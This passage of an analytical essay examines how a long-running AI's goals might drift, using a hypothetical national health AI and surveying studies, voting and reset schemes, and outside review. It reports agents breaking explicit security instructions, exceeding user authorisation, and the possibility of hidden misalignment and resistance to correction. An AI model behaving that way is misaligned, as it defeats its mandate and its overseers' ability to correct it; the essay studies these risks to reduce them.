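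Copying would matter a great deal over a long run, because each departure from the goal would make the next more likely, in effect pushing the AI away from the goal instead of pulling it back. If this push increased the existing drift by 1% a day, drift from random daily changes of 0.001 would typically reach the limit in about 270 days, compared with 10,000 days without the push.

Newer models cope much better with pressure. When Menon and colleagues ran the trading simulation with profit as the goal, every model they tested except GPT-4o mini showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. They then had the newer models continue for ten steps from the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually identified the right goal but struggled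 to follow it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the right goal.

In a longer version, where GPT-4o mini's record contained 32 steps pursuing a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old shares. In the simulated emergency room, however, almost every model recovered, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund. Some of the apparent drift came from vague instructions, since GPT-5 mini followed the goal perfectly only when explicitly told to use the whole budget, including shares it already held.

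GPT-5.1's recovery looks like the pull back in the calculation, and the other models' failures show that a capable system may lack it. A new version of the health AI that reads its predecessor's files may start from wherever the predecessor had drifted to. Undoing a change may not be enough either. In one run described in *Layered Mutability* (2026), researchers edited an agent's description of itself and later restored the original, but the agent's behaviour stayed nearly as far from its starting point as it had been before the restoration. This was probably because the agent still had the 50 memories it had collected in between.

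Agents also break explicit rules. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 12 programming requests in a row, with standing instructions that favoured one value over another. One set favoured speed and told the agent to rely on stored login details instead of checking them again before sensitive operations. The code contained comments in favour of security, from a colleague's friendly tip to warnings about legal trouble. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini followed the instructions at first but had broken them in all ten runs by the ninth request. The researchers shuffled the requests in every run, so harder requests at the end can't explain the rise in violations.

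Under pressure, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 often abandoned instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but comments urging them to be less careful had little effect. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 instead gave up privacy when comments argued that the full data was more useful. Saebo and colleagues conclude that agents drift towards values they already hold strongly. Many people would be glad that an agent refused to weaken security, but the same tendency means that pressure on the health AI's goals might move it towards the values it learned in training, which may differ from the mandate the country gave it.

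Repeating the same task can help distinguish a steady bias from random changes, because the bias should recur. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examined agents that went beyond what their users had authorised. Among tasks where an agent did so at least once, it did so in about 83–86% of runs on average. That looks more like bias than chance, but the result covers single tasks, not a change that builds up over many.

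An agent's bias may come from the people it deals with. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a Claude agent that ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers kept persuading it to lower prices and give away goods, and it eventually set prices to zero, bought a live fish and went broke. Each concession may have looked like good customer service, but nearly every customer wanted the same thing. Similarly, a health ministry constantly hears from people who want more money for their own hospital or drug, and hardly ever from people who want less.

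Some evidence suggests that drift also tends to limit itself. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured how far language models' predictions diverged from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, over conversations of about eight to ten turns. The divergence fluctuated around a steady level instead of growing, and reminders of the goal usually lowered it. When it was high, it tended to fall on the next turn, which the researchers interpret as a restoring force.

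The estimates don't show the slow corrective pull that would protect a long-running system. A pull that removed 1% of the distance each turn would give a change of about −0.01 times the current distance. The estimate for one model was about −1.05 times, so the divergence on one turn barely depended on the turn before, and there was little accumulated drift to pull back. A short series of random changes also tends to produce a negative figure in this analysis, so ten turns are too few to distinguish drift that stays bounded from drift that keeps wandering further away over years.

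### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

The trading and coding studies changed what an agent read but left the underlying model the same. Over years, developers or the AI itself would also retrain the model and add to its memory. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, November 2025) considers what many such changes might do. Its Alignment Drift Hypothesis holds that an AI that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed and unreliable measures.

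The argument for goal drift is an analogy to thermodynamics. When a warm pot sits in a cold room, the fast-moving molecules are in the pot and the slow ones are outside, which is a very specific arrangement. Random motion spreads the heat out, and the pot cools. An aligned AI is also in a specific state, so random changes should usually move it to a less specific, less aligned one. A burner can keep the pot warm until the gas runs out. Developers might likewise keep an AI aligned through selection only until their fixed tests stop being useful, though Clymer and colleagues suspect that this last parallel is a coincidence.

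They then raise an objection to their own argument. Developers would notice and correct an openly misaligned AI, so the drift would have to lead to hidden misalignment, which is also a very specific state. Random change would favour it only if there were many more ways to be secretly misaligned than to be aligned, if small changes could lead from alignment to hidden misalignment without harming performance, and if long training tended to end up in the larger region. Nobody had tested these claims.

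The objection assumes that developers are watching, so it is much weaker for the health AI. If nobody outside can correct the AI, obvious misalignment can persist as well as hidden misalignment. Unless the AI monitors itself, the simple version of the entropy argument applies.

Clymer and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents to see how fast drift might happen. Each agent began aligned, had its own chance of drifting at each step, and would be either detectable or undetectable if it became misaligned. At each step, the simulation replaced the detectable misaligned agents with aligned ones, whose traits it drew from those in the population.

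The aligned share fell only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Agents that drift quickly become misaligned early, so those still aligned are increasingly the slow drifters. After 10 steps, most of the agents still aligned are ones that typically take longer than 10 steps to drift, and after 20 steps, longer than 20. Roughly the same share of all agents therefore becomes misaligned between steps 10 and 20 as between 20 and 40, or between 40 and 80.

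If each doubling of time cost two percentage points, for example, a population that started on day one would lose about 20 points in 1,000 days, 30 in a century and 57 in a million years. It would take about three trillion years to lose everything. The outcome depends on the starting population, however. Starting with fewer agents that drifted very slowly gave misalignment more time to build up before the rate levelled off.

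The slowdown also requires removing the agents that drift. A single health AI has no population to select from, and running a thousand copies would help only if something could tell which ones had drifted and shut them down.

Clymer and colleagues ran a small experiment on whether a model becomes misaligned when nobody selects for alignment. They trained Llama-3-70B on ordinary instruction-following data and tested whether it became more willing to break the law to gain power or protect itself. It changed very little. GPT-4o mini changed more, but its misalignment rose and then fell, which does not fit the hypothesis. The researchers could not explain why the two models differed.

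Some researchers guess that the hypothesis that an AI's goals drift over time is either wrong or harmless. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's developers did not train it to be harmless or honest, yet its reasoning was still mostly benign. In most known cases of misalignment, models seemed to be imitating characters from their training data or repeating behaviour that training had rewarded, rather than pursuing goals they had stumbled upon. Even if the hypothesis is right, drift may be too slow to matter. People often keep roughly the same values for a decade or more, and AI systems might too.

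However, they expect future systems to go through more training and carry longer memories, both of which could speed up drift. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* gives a more pessimistic view. It argues that an AI with largely benign motivations at release could develop dangerous ones during use, and considers this the most plausible way for consistent hostile behaviour to arise in the near future. Tests before release would miss these dangerous motivations because they would not exist yet.

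### From forty steps to thirty years

The first handover experiment by Menon and colleagues lasted 40 steps in total, and the longer version lasted 52. If one step stands for one day of the health AI's work, random changes of 0.001 would have produced a typical distance of 0.006 after 40 days, the steady bias 0.004, and random changes with the pull back 0.005. These distances are too close to tell apart in an experiment of that length, although the steady bias leads to failure in under three years, random changes alone in about 27, and random changes with the pull back practically never.

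Running many copies at once solves part of the problem. A hundred copies that each ran for 40 days would be enough to detect a steady bias of 0.0001, if someone could measure their goals accurately. But more short runs wouldn't reveal the effect of a 1% pull, which takes about 100 days to become large, or any bias that appears only after the system has accumulated a long record, met a new kind of crisis or gone through several upgrades.

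Some problems occur only in long runs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes how agents that compress their records to save space can silently lose safety rules that have not come up recently. It also describes simulated vending businesses that ran for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong and rarely recovered, a split that gradual drift would not produce. The survey finds no general, tested theory of how agents deteriorate over long runs, so there is no established formula for predicting long runs from a short experiment.

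Some trials run longer, but only for weeks or months. Emergence AI's *Emergence World* ran many agents in a simulation for weeks and reports that their behaviour drifted. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes agents working on open-ended goals such as raising money for charity. OpenAI's o3 regularly abandoned its assigned goals to work on spreadsheets, and agents from late 2025 did substantially better. The pressure studies also tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their drift scores probably overstate how easily current models drift under pressure. The scores could still understate the drift that years of weaker pressure would cause, because the agents faced an artificial choice between two goals and had no time to change gradually.

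Drift can be measured while an AI is in service, but only roughly. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) evaluated one company's agent repeatedly over several weeks and modelled its changes as random. In this model, the company's uncertainty about the agent's performance grew with the square root of the time since the last evaluation. After about five weeks, that uncertainty would be as large as the largest change seen after any update, but the data were compatible with anything from one week to 21.

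Uncertainty of this kind greatly affects a long forecast, because the average time that random drift takes to reach a limit is inversely proportional to the square of the typical daily change. If the health AI's typical change were 0.003 a day instead of 0.001, it would reach the limit in about three years on average, not 27. If the change were 0.0003, it would take about 300 years.

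## Judging how much an AI can correct its own errors

The 693-day half-life assumes that nothing catches the health AI's errors before they do harm. A capable AI would presumably check its own work. It could have several copies of itself decide each question, act only on the majority's choice, and go back to an earlier version if its behaviour changed. If these checks worked well enough, the risk might stay small over any period that matters, even without outside help. This is the best argument against the claim that failure is nearly certain, and the mathematics behind it dates from 1952.

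### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked how to build a dependable machine out of parts that sometimes fail. He started with errors that build up. If a memory circuit holding a single yes or no has a one-in-1,000 chance of flipping on every cycle, the stored answer has only a 57% chance of being right after 1,000 cycles and is no better than a coin toss after 10,000. Gács (1986) later wrote that information stored during a computation decays, so the machine has to maintain it actively.

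Von Neumann's remedy was to feed the same information to several identical machines and accept the answer that most of them give. If three machines each have a 1% chance of being wrong and fail independently, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them fail. The chance that exactly two fail is 3 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99, and the chance that all three fail is one in a million. Together these give the majority a 0.000298 chance of being wrong, or about one in 3,400.

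The part that counts the votes can fail too. If it gives the wrong output once in 1,000 times, the whole system is wrong about 1.3 times in 1,000. Better machines would hardly help, because a system that ends in a single part can't be more reliable than that part.

To get around this limit, von Neumann sent each signal along a bundle of thousands of lines instead of through a single part. The machine reads the bundle as "yes" if at least 93% of the lines are on and as "no" if at most 7% are, and anything in between counts as a malfunction. After every operation, a restoring stage pushes the lines back towards all on or all off. If a few parts fail, they change only a few lines, and the next restoring stage corrects them.

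If parts fail once in 200 operations, a bundle of 1,000 lines malfunctions about 3% of the time, a bundle of 5,000 about six times in a million, and a bundle of 10,000 about three times in ten billion. Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 lines to run for eight hours between errors. Making the bundles 25% bigger would make the computer about 1,600 times more reliable. If the parts fail more than about 1% of the time, however, the scheme doesn't work with bundles of any size. Von Neumann thought it was impractical with the technology of the day.

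Each extra batch of redundant copies cuts the error rate by roughly the same factor, so even long runs need relatively few copies. If a machine has to perform a thousand times more operations, its error rate per operation must fall a thousandfold to keep the total risk the same. A fixed number of extra copies achieves that, and adding the same number again allows another thousandfold increase. The number of copies therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations.

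If three copies of the health AI vote on every question and each has a one-in-a-million chance of making a ruinous choice, the chance that a ruinous choice wins is about three in a trillion, assuming the worst case in which any two mistaken copies agree. The half-life then rises from 693 days to about 630,000 years. Five copies would raise it to about 190 billion years, and each further pair would make it roughly 300,000 times longer.

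Even five copies have a constant failure rate, so they would eventually fail. But an AI could add another pair of copies each time its age grew a thousandfold. Its failure rate summed over all time would then be finite, giving it some chance of never failing. This lets the AI lower its failure rate without outside help, but only if the copies fail independently.

### The case for stability over millions of years

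Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, applies this mathematics to an institution that is run by AIs of roughly human ability, has uncontested military and economic power, and wants to keep pursuing some goal. The paper argues that the institution could do so for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

An AI institution that runs without end would first have to remember its goal. A written constitution leaves gaps, so the institution would store whole artificial minds that had learned the goal thoroughly and could be consulted about new cases. Error-correcting codes can protect this record using less storage than plain copying. For long messages, a small, fixed proportion of extra storage makes the chance of an error as low as desired. The institution would keep copies in many places and replace any destroyed by an earthquake or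 fire, so only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could remove them all.

This would nearly settle the matter if an AI's goals were stored in a separate file that learning never changed. But people's values seem to be spread over many habits and intuitions, which experience can change, and an AI's might be too. Forethought therefore adds ways to limit drift in the AIs that do the work.

Suppose the health AI faces an epidemic of a new kind. It starts several fresh copies of its original version, which have not had time to drift, and briefs each one differently. If their verdicts depend on the order in which they heard the arguments, the verdicts are being determined by something other than the merits. The copy that has run hospital budgets for ten years works under supervisors that have seen much less. They may not be able to judge each of its choices, but they can block any that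 look catastrophic. For jobs that need little memory, the AI resets its working copies often. Where drift is random, it takes a majority vote among copies with slightly different histories.

In the drift model with random daily changes, a reset every year cuts the chance of crossing the limit within a century from 99% to below one in 10,000. A yearly reset also keeps the steady bias from carrying the AI past the limit, since in a year the bias moves it only about a third of the way there.

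But the reset copy doesn't know which bacteria have become resistant since it was made, and giving it that information changes it. Forethought's paper acknowledges that error correction ensures a machine stores data and runs programs correctly, but does not protect against changes that come from processing data correctly. If ten years of accurate budgets lead the health AI to value saving money for its own sake, error correction won't catch the change, because no bit has flipped. Every copy that reads the same budgets may change in the same way.

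The meaning of an AI's goal can also change while the AI is running. If doctors learn to slow ageing, a health AI will have to decide whether old age is a disease, and its original version may not provide an answer.

Forethought suggests that an institution worried about drift could choose a safe but second-rate option whenever its copies disagreed, and then avoid whatever had caused the disagreement. At the extreme, it could stop philosophical inquiry and even technological progress so that no unfamiliar questions came up. Forethought is therefore most confident about stability over millions of years on Earth, because an institution could last that long in complete stagnation. It considers the arguments about storage and defence against enemies solid, and the argument about goals somewhat less certain. It knows of no credible objection to total stability, but has no argument that rules out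 every source of drift.

The health AI can't escape the problem by stagnating, because bacteria keep evolving even if it ignores new information about them. The argument also starts with AIs that already have the right goal, which the paper treats as something people could achieve with enough time and effort.

### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) has since tested the voting part with language models. It used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes 1,048,575 moves. The best models of the time usually failed beyond five or six disks when asked to write out all the moves themselves.

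The researchers' system, MAKER, handed every move to separate calls of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each call received a strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. MAKER kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If each answer is wrong with probability u, and all the wrong answers agree, the wrong one wins with probability

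u^k / (u^k + (1 − u)^k)

where k is the lead that an answer needs. At an error rate of one in 1,000, which is about what the researchers saw, a single call per move has practically no chance of finishing the puzzle. A lead of two votes gives a 35% chance, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. In the actual run, MAKER made every move correctly. The lead it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, as von Neumann's work would suggest.

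Even here, errors were not fully independent. MAKER threw away answers that were very long or badly formatted, because they were often signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. When a program repaired bad formatting instead, the first two votes on a move were both wrong far more often than if errors had been independent. A few moves had unusually high error rates for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

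A health ministry's decisions often differ from the puzzle. The puzzle's rules settle which move is right, so the researchers could measure the error rate beforehand and check the result afterwards, and the question included the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from coming up with one. They leave the second mostly to future work, because ideas may involve uncertainty that voting can't remove.

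Most importantly, the right answer was also the most common one. Voting favours the answer that most voters already lean towards. If 60% of the copies favour a wrong answer, it wins 77% of the time when winning takes a three-vote lead, and 98% when it takes a ten-vote lead. Whether farmers may use the last effective antibiotic, for example, depends partly on how much a country values cheap meat now against treatable infections later. If every copy of the AI has learned a slightly wrong view of that trade-off, more votes only make the mistake more likely.

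*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) applies the theory of error-correcting codes to groups of agents and draws a similar boundary. It counts MAKER as an example of the structure its theorems describe, but the theorems don't cover general debates between models, where messages can be both persuasive and wrong.

### When the copies share a mistake

Voting loses most of its benefit if the copies make even a small share of their errors together. The table again assumes that each copy of the health AI has an error rate of one in a million, and varies the share of errors that all the copies make at once.

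| Share of errors common to all copies | Half-life with one copy | With three copies | With five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 693 days | 630,000 years | 190 billion years |
| 1% | 693 days | 190 years | 190 years |
| 10% | 693 days | 19 years | 19 years |

If the copies share even 1% of their errors, the fourth and fifth add no protection. A hidden flaw that either exists from the start or never does would add a one-time risk that no number of identical copies would reduce.

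Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 student programs shows how common causes arise. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Most versions were very good, and six never failed. Yet on 1,255 of the inputs two or more versions failed together, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. On two inputs, eight versions failed. A later analysis found that some students had made the same logical mistake, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same awkward cases. Although the students worked separately, their programs failed together because some parts of the problem were harder than others.

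Even different language models learn from largely the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, and that a model judging others tended to favour those similar to itself.

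Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and answers to exam questions may not be a good guide to decisions about a country. Still, the results suggest that a more capable AI may not be a better check on itself. Forethought claims only that majority votes remove drift that is effectively random. An isolated AI could try to make its copies more varied, for example by training them on different material, but its own errors could affect which material it chose.

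### Repair by later versions

An AI can also correct itself over time, because each version can look for flaws in the one before. In the 2012 discussion of Yudkowsky's argument, one participant objected that nobody can assume a bug will survive a billion rewrites, since the fourth or tenth generation might find it. A badly made AI might still get by, fixing itself as it grew smarter and learned more about its purpose.

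One argument is that how much an AI can correct its own errors depends on where the bug is. If a bug affects how the AI decides what to change, it may also affect what the AI counts as a bug. Later versions would then leave the bug in place or add more.

Both can be right about different flaws. Suppose, using invented figures, that each new version has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, and that the flaw has a 1% chance per version of spreading into the judgement the AI uses to find flaws. Repair then comes first about 91% of the time, so the objector is right that a flaw present at the start does not make failure certain, however many rewrites follow. But if a new flaw appears every ten versions on average, the AI has an even chance of losing its judgement within about 76 versions. Repair defeats the compounding argument only if new flaws stop appearing, or if the chance that they corrupt the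 judgement keeps falling.

The participants then disagreed about goals. The objector thought that an intelligent agent would learn its intended purpose as it learns anything else. The reply was that knowing this purpose, like knowing the mass of the Moon, wouldn't make the agent want to act on it. This seems right. An AI with the wrong figure for the Moon's mass will mispredict the tides and notice, whereas one with the wrong goal may predict everything correctly. Nothing it observes will look like an error unless it already cares about what its designers meant.

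In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano argued that an AI could be built to help people notice and correct its mistakes, and suggested that a roughly corrigible AI will tend to become more so. In his account, an AI that is slightly wrong about what its overseers want still wants to find out, so it helps them correct it and builds successors that are easier to correct. Christiano compared this to a broad basin, in which anything that starts near the middle rolls further in. Designers would then not have to make the AI perfectly corrigible at the start, though they would still have to avoid shocks big enough to knock it out of the basin.

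In the drift model, corrigibility supplies the pull back towards the designers' setting. If this is right, it weakens the compounding argument a good deal, because small errors in the AI's goals would shrink instead of adding up. But the pull depends on overseers who exist and can answer. Without them, the health AI can be corrigible only towards its own record of what they wanted. If that record is wrong by 0.05 on the scale where 0.1 is unacceptable, even a perfect pull will hold the AI at 0.05 for ever. The edge of the basin raises a harder question, because an AI that wants correction in general may have a blind spot about one subject and resist correction there without noticing. Nobody has tested over many generations whether real systems move towards the centre of the basin.

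### Ellen and Landry's argument that correction can't keep up

Remmelt Ellen, drawing on the work of Forrest Landry, argues that no amount of self-correction can contain change in the long run. *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* makes this argument about an AI that maintains itself, including its mines, factories and power stations, without people.

Such an AI has to replace its worn-out parts and keep learning, so its hardware and code constantly vary. Variants that happen to help themselves persist become more common, whether or not anybody intended it. Ellen argues that this evolution acts on the whole physical system, including features of the hardware that the AI's software doesn't represent. To stop harmful variants, the AI would have to detect their effects, model them, simulate what follows, compare the result with its values and correct it. Each step misses something, and these errors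 accumulate. Since machines can operate in conditions that would kill people, Ellen expects the changes the AI fails to correct to make the Earth uninhabitable for us within hundreds of years at most.

The most persuasive part of the argument is that errors become harder to identify as systems become more complex. A machine can correct a flipped bit by comparing it with a stored copy, but to correct a sentence it has to understand the context, since "kill" means one thing in a threat and another in a film title. A trained network may contain hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. For a whole industrial system, it is hard even to define the correct state. Any controller that makes the corrections can also make errors, so it needs correcting too.

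One reader of the essay asked why the AI could not keep a fixed core, protected by redundancy, that holds its goals and directs other systems that adapt. Another thought the selection pressure would be so weak, and a superintelligent AI so good at reducing errors, that the effect might not be measurable before the Sun dies. A third doubted that a single system under no threat would evolve at all. Ellen answered that a single AI is a changing population of parts, and that an AI with a better model of the world will also have larger effects to keep track of.

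Forethought also considers evolution. It notes that biological evolution relies on copying errors, which digital systems can almost eliminate, and thinks that resets and supervision could handle the remaining variation. Ellen's reply to this kind of argument is that learning also creates new variants, without any copying error. Both sides accept that a machine can preserve its data almost perfectly and that the danger lies in what it learns.

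Ellen shows that an AI can't track all its effects, but this doesn't establish that the untracked ones will add up to a disaster. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without tracking individual air molecules. In terms of the drift model, Ellen and Landry in effect claim that there is a steady bias, and that it is stronger than any pull the AI could supply. The bias may exist, but the essay does not measure it, and Ellen leaves the calculation of rates to others. The essay's main numerical support is an extrapolation of a thousand years of growing energy use, which would make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in under 400 years. That trend would be equally fatal without AI, and an AI that could make this calculation would have a strong reason to end the trend.

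Copies of an AI can also check one another, as von Neumann's lines do, without a final controller at the top. The regress, in which each controller needs another to check it, returns only if the copies share the mistake.

### What perfect correction preserves

If Ellen and Landry are wrong and self-correction works perfectly, the health AI has a different problem. Suppose its original goal was to minimise deaths in hospital, and so it closes rural clinics. Every safeguard then helps keep the clinics closed. The stored goal stays intact, the fresh copies confirm that closing clinics serves it, and the supervisors stop any working copy that starts taking deaths at home into account, because by their standard that copy has drifted.

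An AI that drifted to a bad goal might eventually drift away from it, but more likely to another bad goal than to the right one. Among humans, imperfect transfers of power between rulers have so far saved people from many bad regimes. Formation Research, a group that studies how bad arrangements might become permanent, cites North Korea, where each change of leader has brought some variation despite great efforts to prevent it. Digital rulers could lack this source of change because they need not have successors.

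Formation Research accepts Forethought's claim about stability and looks for ways to reduce that stability. It suggests adding random noise to an AI's internal settings while it runs, building in regular restarts, or designing the AI to wear out after a time. Noise would make the AI worse at everything, including the tasks people want it to do well. A restart restores the same wrong goal, so it helps only by briefly interrupting the AI's control, which lets someone else step in. An AI that could redesign itself might remove any of these features, and the group says its proposals are meant for systems of roughly human ability.

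The Forethought paper also describes the permanence of a badly chosen goal as a possible existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's whole future. It suggests that a good institution might be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes. For the health AI, that would mean protecting the stored goal against accidents and its own drift while still letting a referendum rewrite it. But then somebody outside the AI could correct it, so the compounding argument would no longer apply.

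### Where the standard lies

An AI finds its own errors by comparing itself with some standard. Its self-correction deserves credit only if that standard lies outside the thing being corrected, because otherwise the error could have changed the standard too.

| Error | Standard for correcting it | Could the error affect the standard? |
|---|---|---|
| A flipped bit in the stored goal | Copies on other machines | No, unless one event damages them all |
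| A misread table | The same table, read by other copies | Only if the copies misread it in the same way |
| A wrong forecast of drug resistance | The bacteria | No, but the answer may come too late |
| Drift since the last reset | An earlier version | Not directly, but that version may misunderstand a new situation |
| A flaw in the judgement that looks for flaws | The same judgement | Yes |
| A wrong goal on the first day | The goal itself | Yes |

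A standard can lie outside the AI even if no person has the power to correct the AI. The health AI could ask the public every year what it wants and adjust its policies to the answers. That would be a real check on a wrong goal, but it would last only as long as the AI chose to treat the answers as binding. It would also weaken if the AI wrote the questions or controlled the news people read before answering.

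Suppose that of every 100 irrecoverable failures the health AI would cause, 90 are random slips, nine are bad forecasts that a trial in one district would expose, and one is a misjudgement of what people want that every copy shares. If the AI is credited with correcting the first 99, its error rate falls from one in a million to one in 100 million. Its half-life rises from 693 days to 190 years, and its chance of surviving a century rises from practically zero to 69%. A 99% chance would require shared misjudgements to make up no more than about one in 3,600 of the original failures.

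The chance that the starting goal is wrong has to be counted separately, because the AI cannot correct that error by checking itself against the same goal. If there is a 5% chance that the designers got the goal badly wrong, the 69% falls to about 66%.

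## Calculating what stopping after each task saves

A government that distrusts an AI with no end date could use the same AI for one task at a time. For example, it could have the health AI plan next winter's flu vaccinations, let it make 1,000 high-stakes decisions, and switch it off when the plan is finished. If the error rate stays at one in a million per decision, we can calculate how much safety comes from switching the AI off and how much comes from what people do afterwards.

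### The same million decisions, cut into tasks

One such task has a 0.1% chance of causing an irrecoverable failure. The chance is 1% over ten tasks and 63% over a thousand. An AI that never stops makes its millionth decision after 1,000 days, and by then its risk is also 63%. Under the constant-rate formula, the risk is the same whether the million decisions come in one run or a thousand.

Stopping after each task does not by itself lower the risk per decision. A supplier could truthfully advertise that 99.9% of its jobs end safely, but a country that ordered 693 of them would have about an even chance of at least one disaster.

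People can lower the rate of irrecoverable failures by reviewing the AI's work between tasks. If reviewers whom the AI does not control catch 90% of its errors before they do lasting harm, one decision in 10 million ends in an irrecoverable failure. The risk over a thousand tasks falls from 63% to about 9.5%.

| Tasks of 1,000 decisions | No outside check | 90% of errors caught in time | 99% of errors caught in time |
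|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 1% |
| 10,000 | practically certain | 63% | 9.5% |

The checked system follows the same curve as the unchecked one, but ten times more slowly. A government that kept ordering tasks forever would still be certain to have a failure eventually, unless its reviewers kept improving.

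Reviewers have the best chance of catching errors in time when a task ends in a proposal. A vaccination plan has no effect until an official signs it, so a reviewer can strike out a disastrous line before then. If the AI issues licences and signs contracts as it goes, a reviewer at the end of the task may find an error only after it has done harm. The 90% would then depend on how quickly harm becomes permanent. Withdrawing an antibiotic licence after a week might still keep the drug effective, but after five years it probably wouldn't.

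Extra reviewers, like extra copies of the AI, help only if they don't all miss the same errors. If half of the errors the first reviewer misses are ones nobody would catch, then 5% of all errors get through however many people check, and the risk over a thousand tasks can't fall below 4.9%.

### What people gain from the pauses

Part of the benefit comes from asking the AI to do less. A government that ordered ten tasks a year would get 10,000 decisions instead of 365,000, and its risk in the first year would be 1% instead of 31%. The risk would reach 63% after a century, when the tasks add up to a million decisions. An AI that never stops makes that many in under three years. People would have to make the other 355,000 decisions a year themselves, making some mistakes of their own, or leave them unmade.

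A pause also allows a reset, which clears drift. In the drift example, where the limit is 0.1, random changes bring the typical drift to about 0.005 after 30 days, and the next run starts from zero. The steady bias adds another 0.003 per run.

Few resets would be this clean, because some of the drift may survive in the notes that the next run needs. If a share c of the drift survives each monthly reset, the steady bias levels off at

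0.003 / (1 − c)

If 90% of the drift survives each reset, the bias stays at 0.03, well inside the limit. It reaches 0.1 only if 97% survives. An incomplete reset is therefore much better than none, provided it returns to the same tested version every time. A government that used last month's AI as the new starting point would keep all of the drift. Even a perfect reset does not prevent the one-in-a-million errors.

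People can also decline to order another task. This option helps most if the AI may have a hidden flaw that sometimes causes harmless errors. Take the earlier example, in which there is a 1% chance of faulty training data and a flawed AI causes an irrecoverable failure once in 10,000 decisions. Assume that it also makes ten odd but harmless errors for every irrecoverable failure, and that the government cancels the programme after any task that contains a harmless error. In each task, the flawed AI has a 63% chance of making at least one harmless error and a 9.5% chance of causing an irrecoverable failure. Its chance of ever causing an irrecoverable failure is about 14%, however many tasks are ordered, whereas a flawed AI that nobody could cancel would be certain to cause one eventually. Because there is only a 1% chance that the flaw exists, the option to cancel reduces the risk from it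 from 1% to 0.14%.

The example assumes that a sound AI never makes odd errors. A real one would, so the government would cancel some good systems or excuse some bad ones. It might also never use the option to stop, because each new task adds only 0.1% to the risk and is easy to approve. Approving a thousand such tasks one at a time carries the same 63% risk as approving the whole run at once.

Arbital gives another reason to expect task-limited AI to be safer. Such an AI needs only as much power as its task takes, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. An AI that can draft a vaccination plan but can't issue licences has fewer ways to ruin an antibiotic, so its error rate should be lower. This gain comes from the narrow powers, not the stopping, and in principle an AI that never stopped could have them too.

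### Errors that grow with the length of a task

Assuming a constant error rate leaves out one reason to prefer short tasks. An early mistake can lead a machine into situations where it makes mistakes more often. Researchers have studied this closely in imitation learning, where a machine learns by copying an expert's recorded decisions.

Suppose a machine departs from its expert once in 10,000 decisions while it stays in situations that the recordings cover. The first slip may take it somewhere the expert never went, and in the worst case every later decision is wrong. The chance that it has slipped by decision t is about t/10,000. Adding these chances over T decisions gives about T²/20,000 wrong decisions. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that errors can grow with the square of the task's length in this way. Their general upper bound, T²ε for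 a slip rate of ε, is twice the figure in this simple case.

By that bound, a run of 100 decisions contains at most one wrong decision on average, and a run of 1,000 contains at most 100. Ten separate runs of 100 contain at most ten in total. Splitting the work into ten tasks can therefore cut errors of this kind to a tenth, but it would not reduce them if the error rate were constant. Each run must also start in a situation that the recordings cover. For the health AI, restoring an old copy of the software would not be enough, because the country would also have to be back in a familiar condition.

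*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduces DAgger, a method that avoids the quadratic growth but takes more of the expert's time. DAgger trains a machine on the expert's recordings, lets it run, and collects the situations it reaches. The expert marks the right decision for each one, and the machine trains again on everything collected so far. Repeating this cycle teaches the machine to recover from its mistakes. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at a kart-racing game and at Super Mario Bros.

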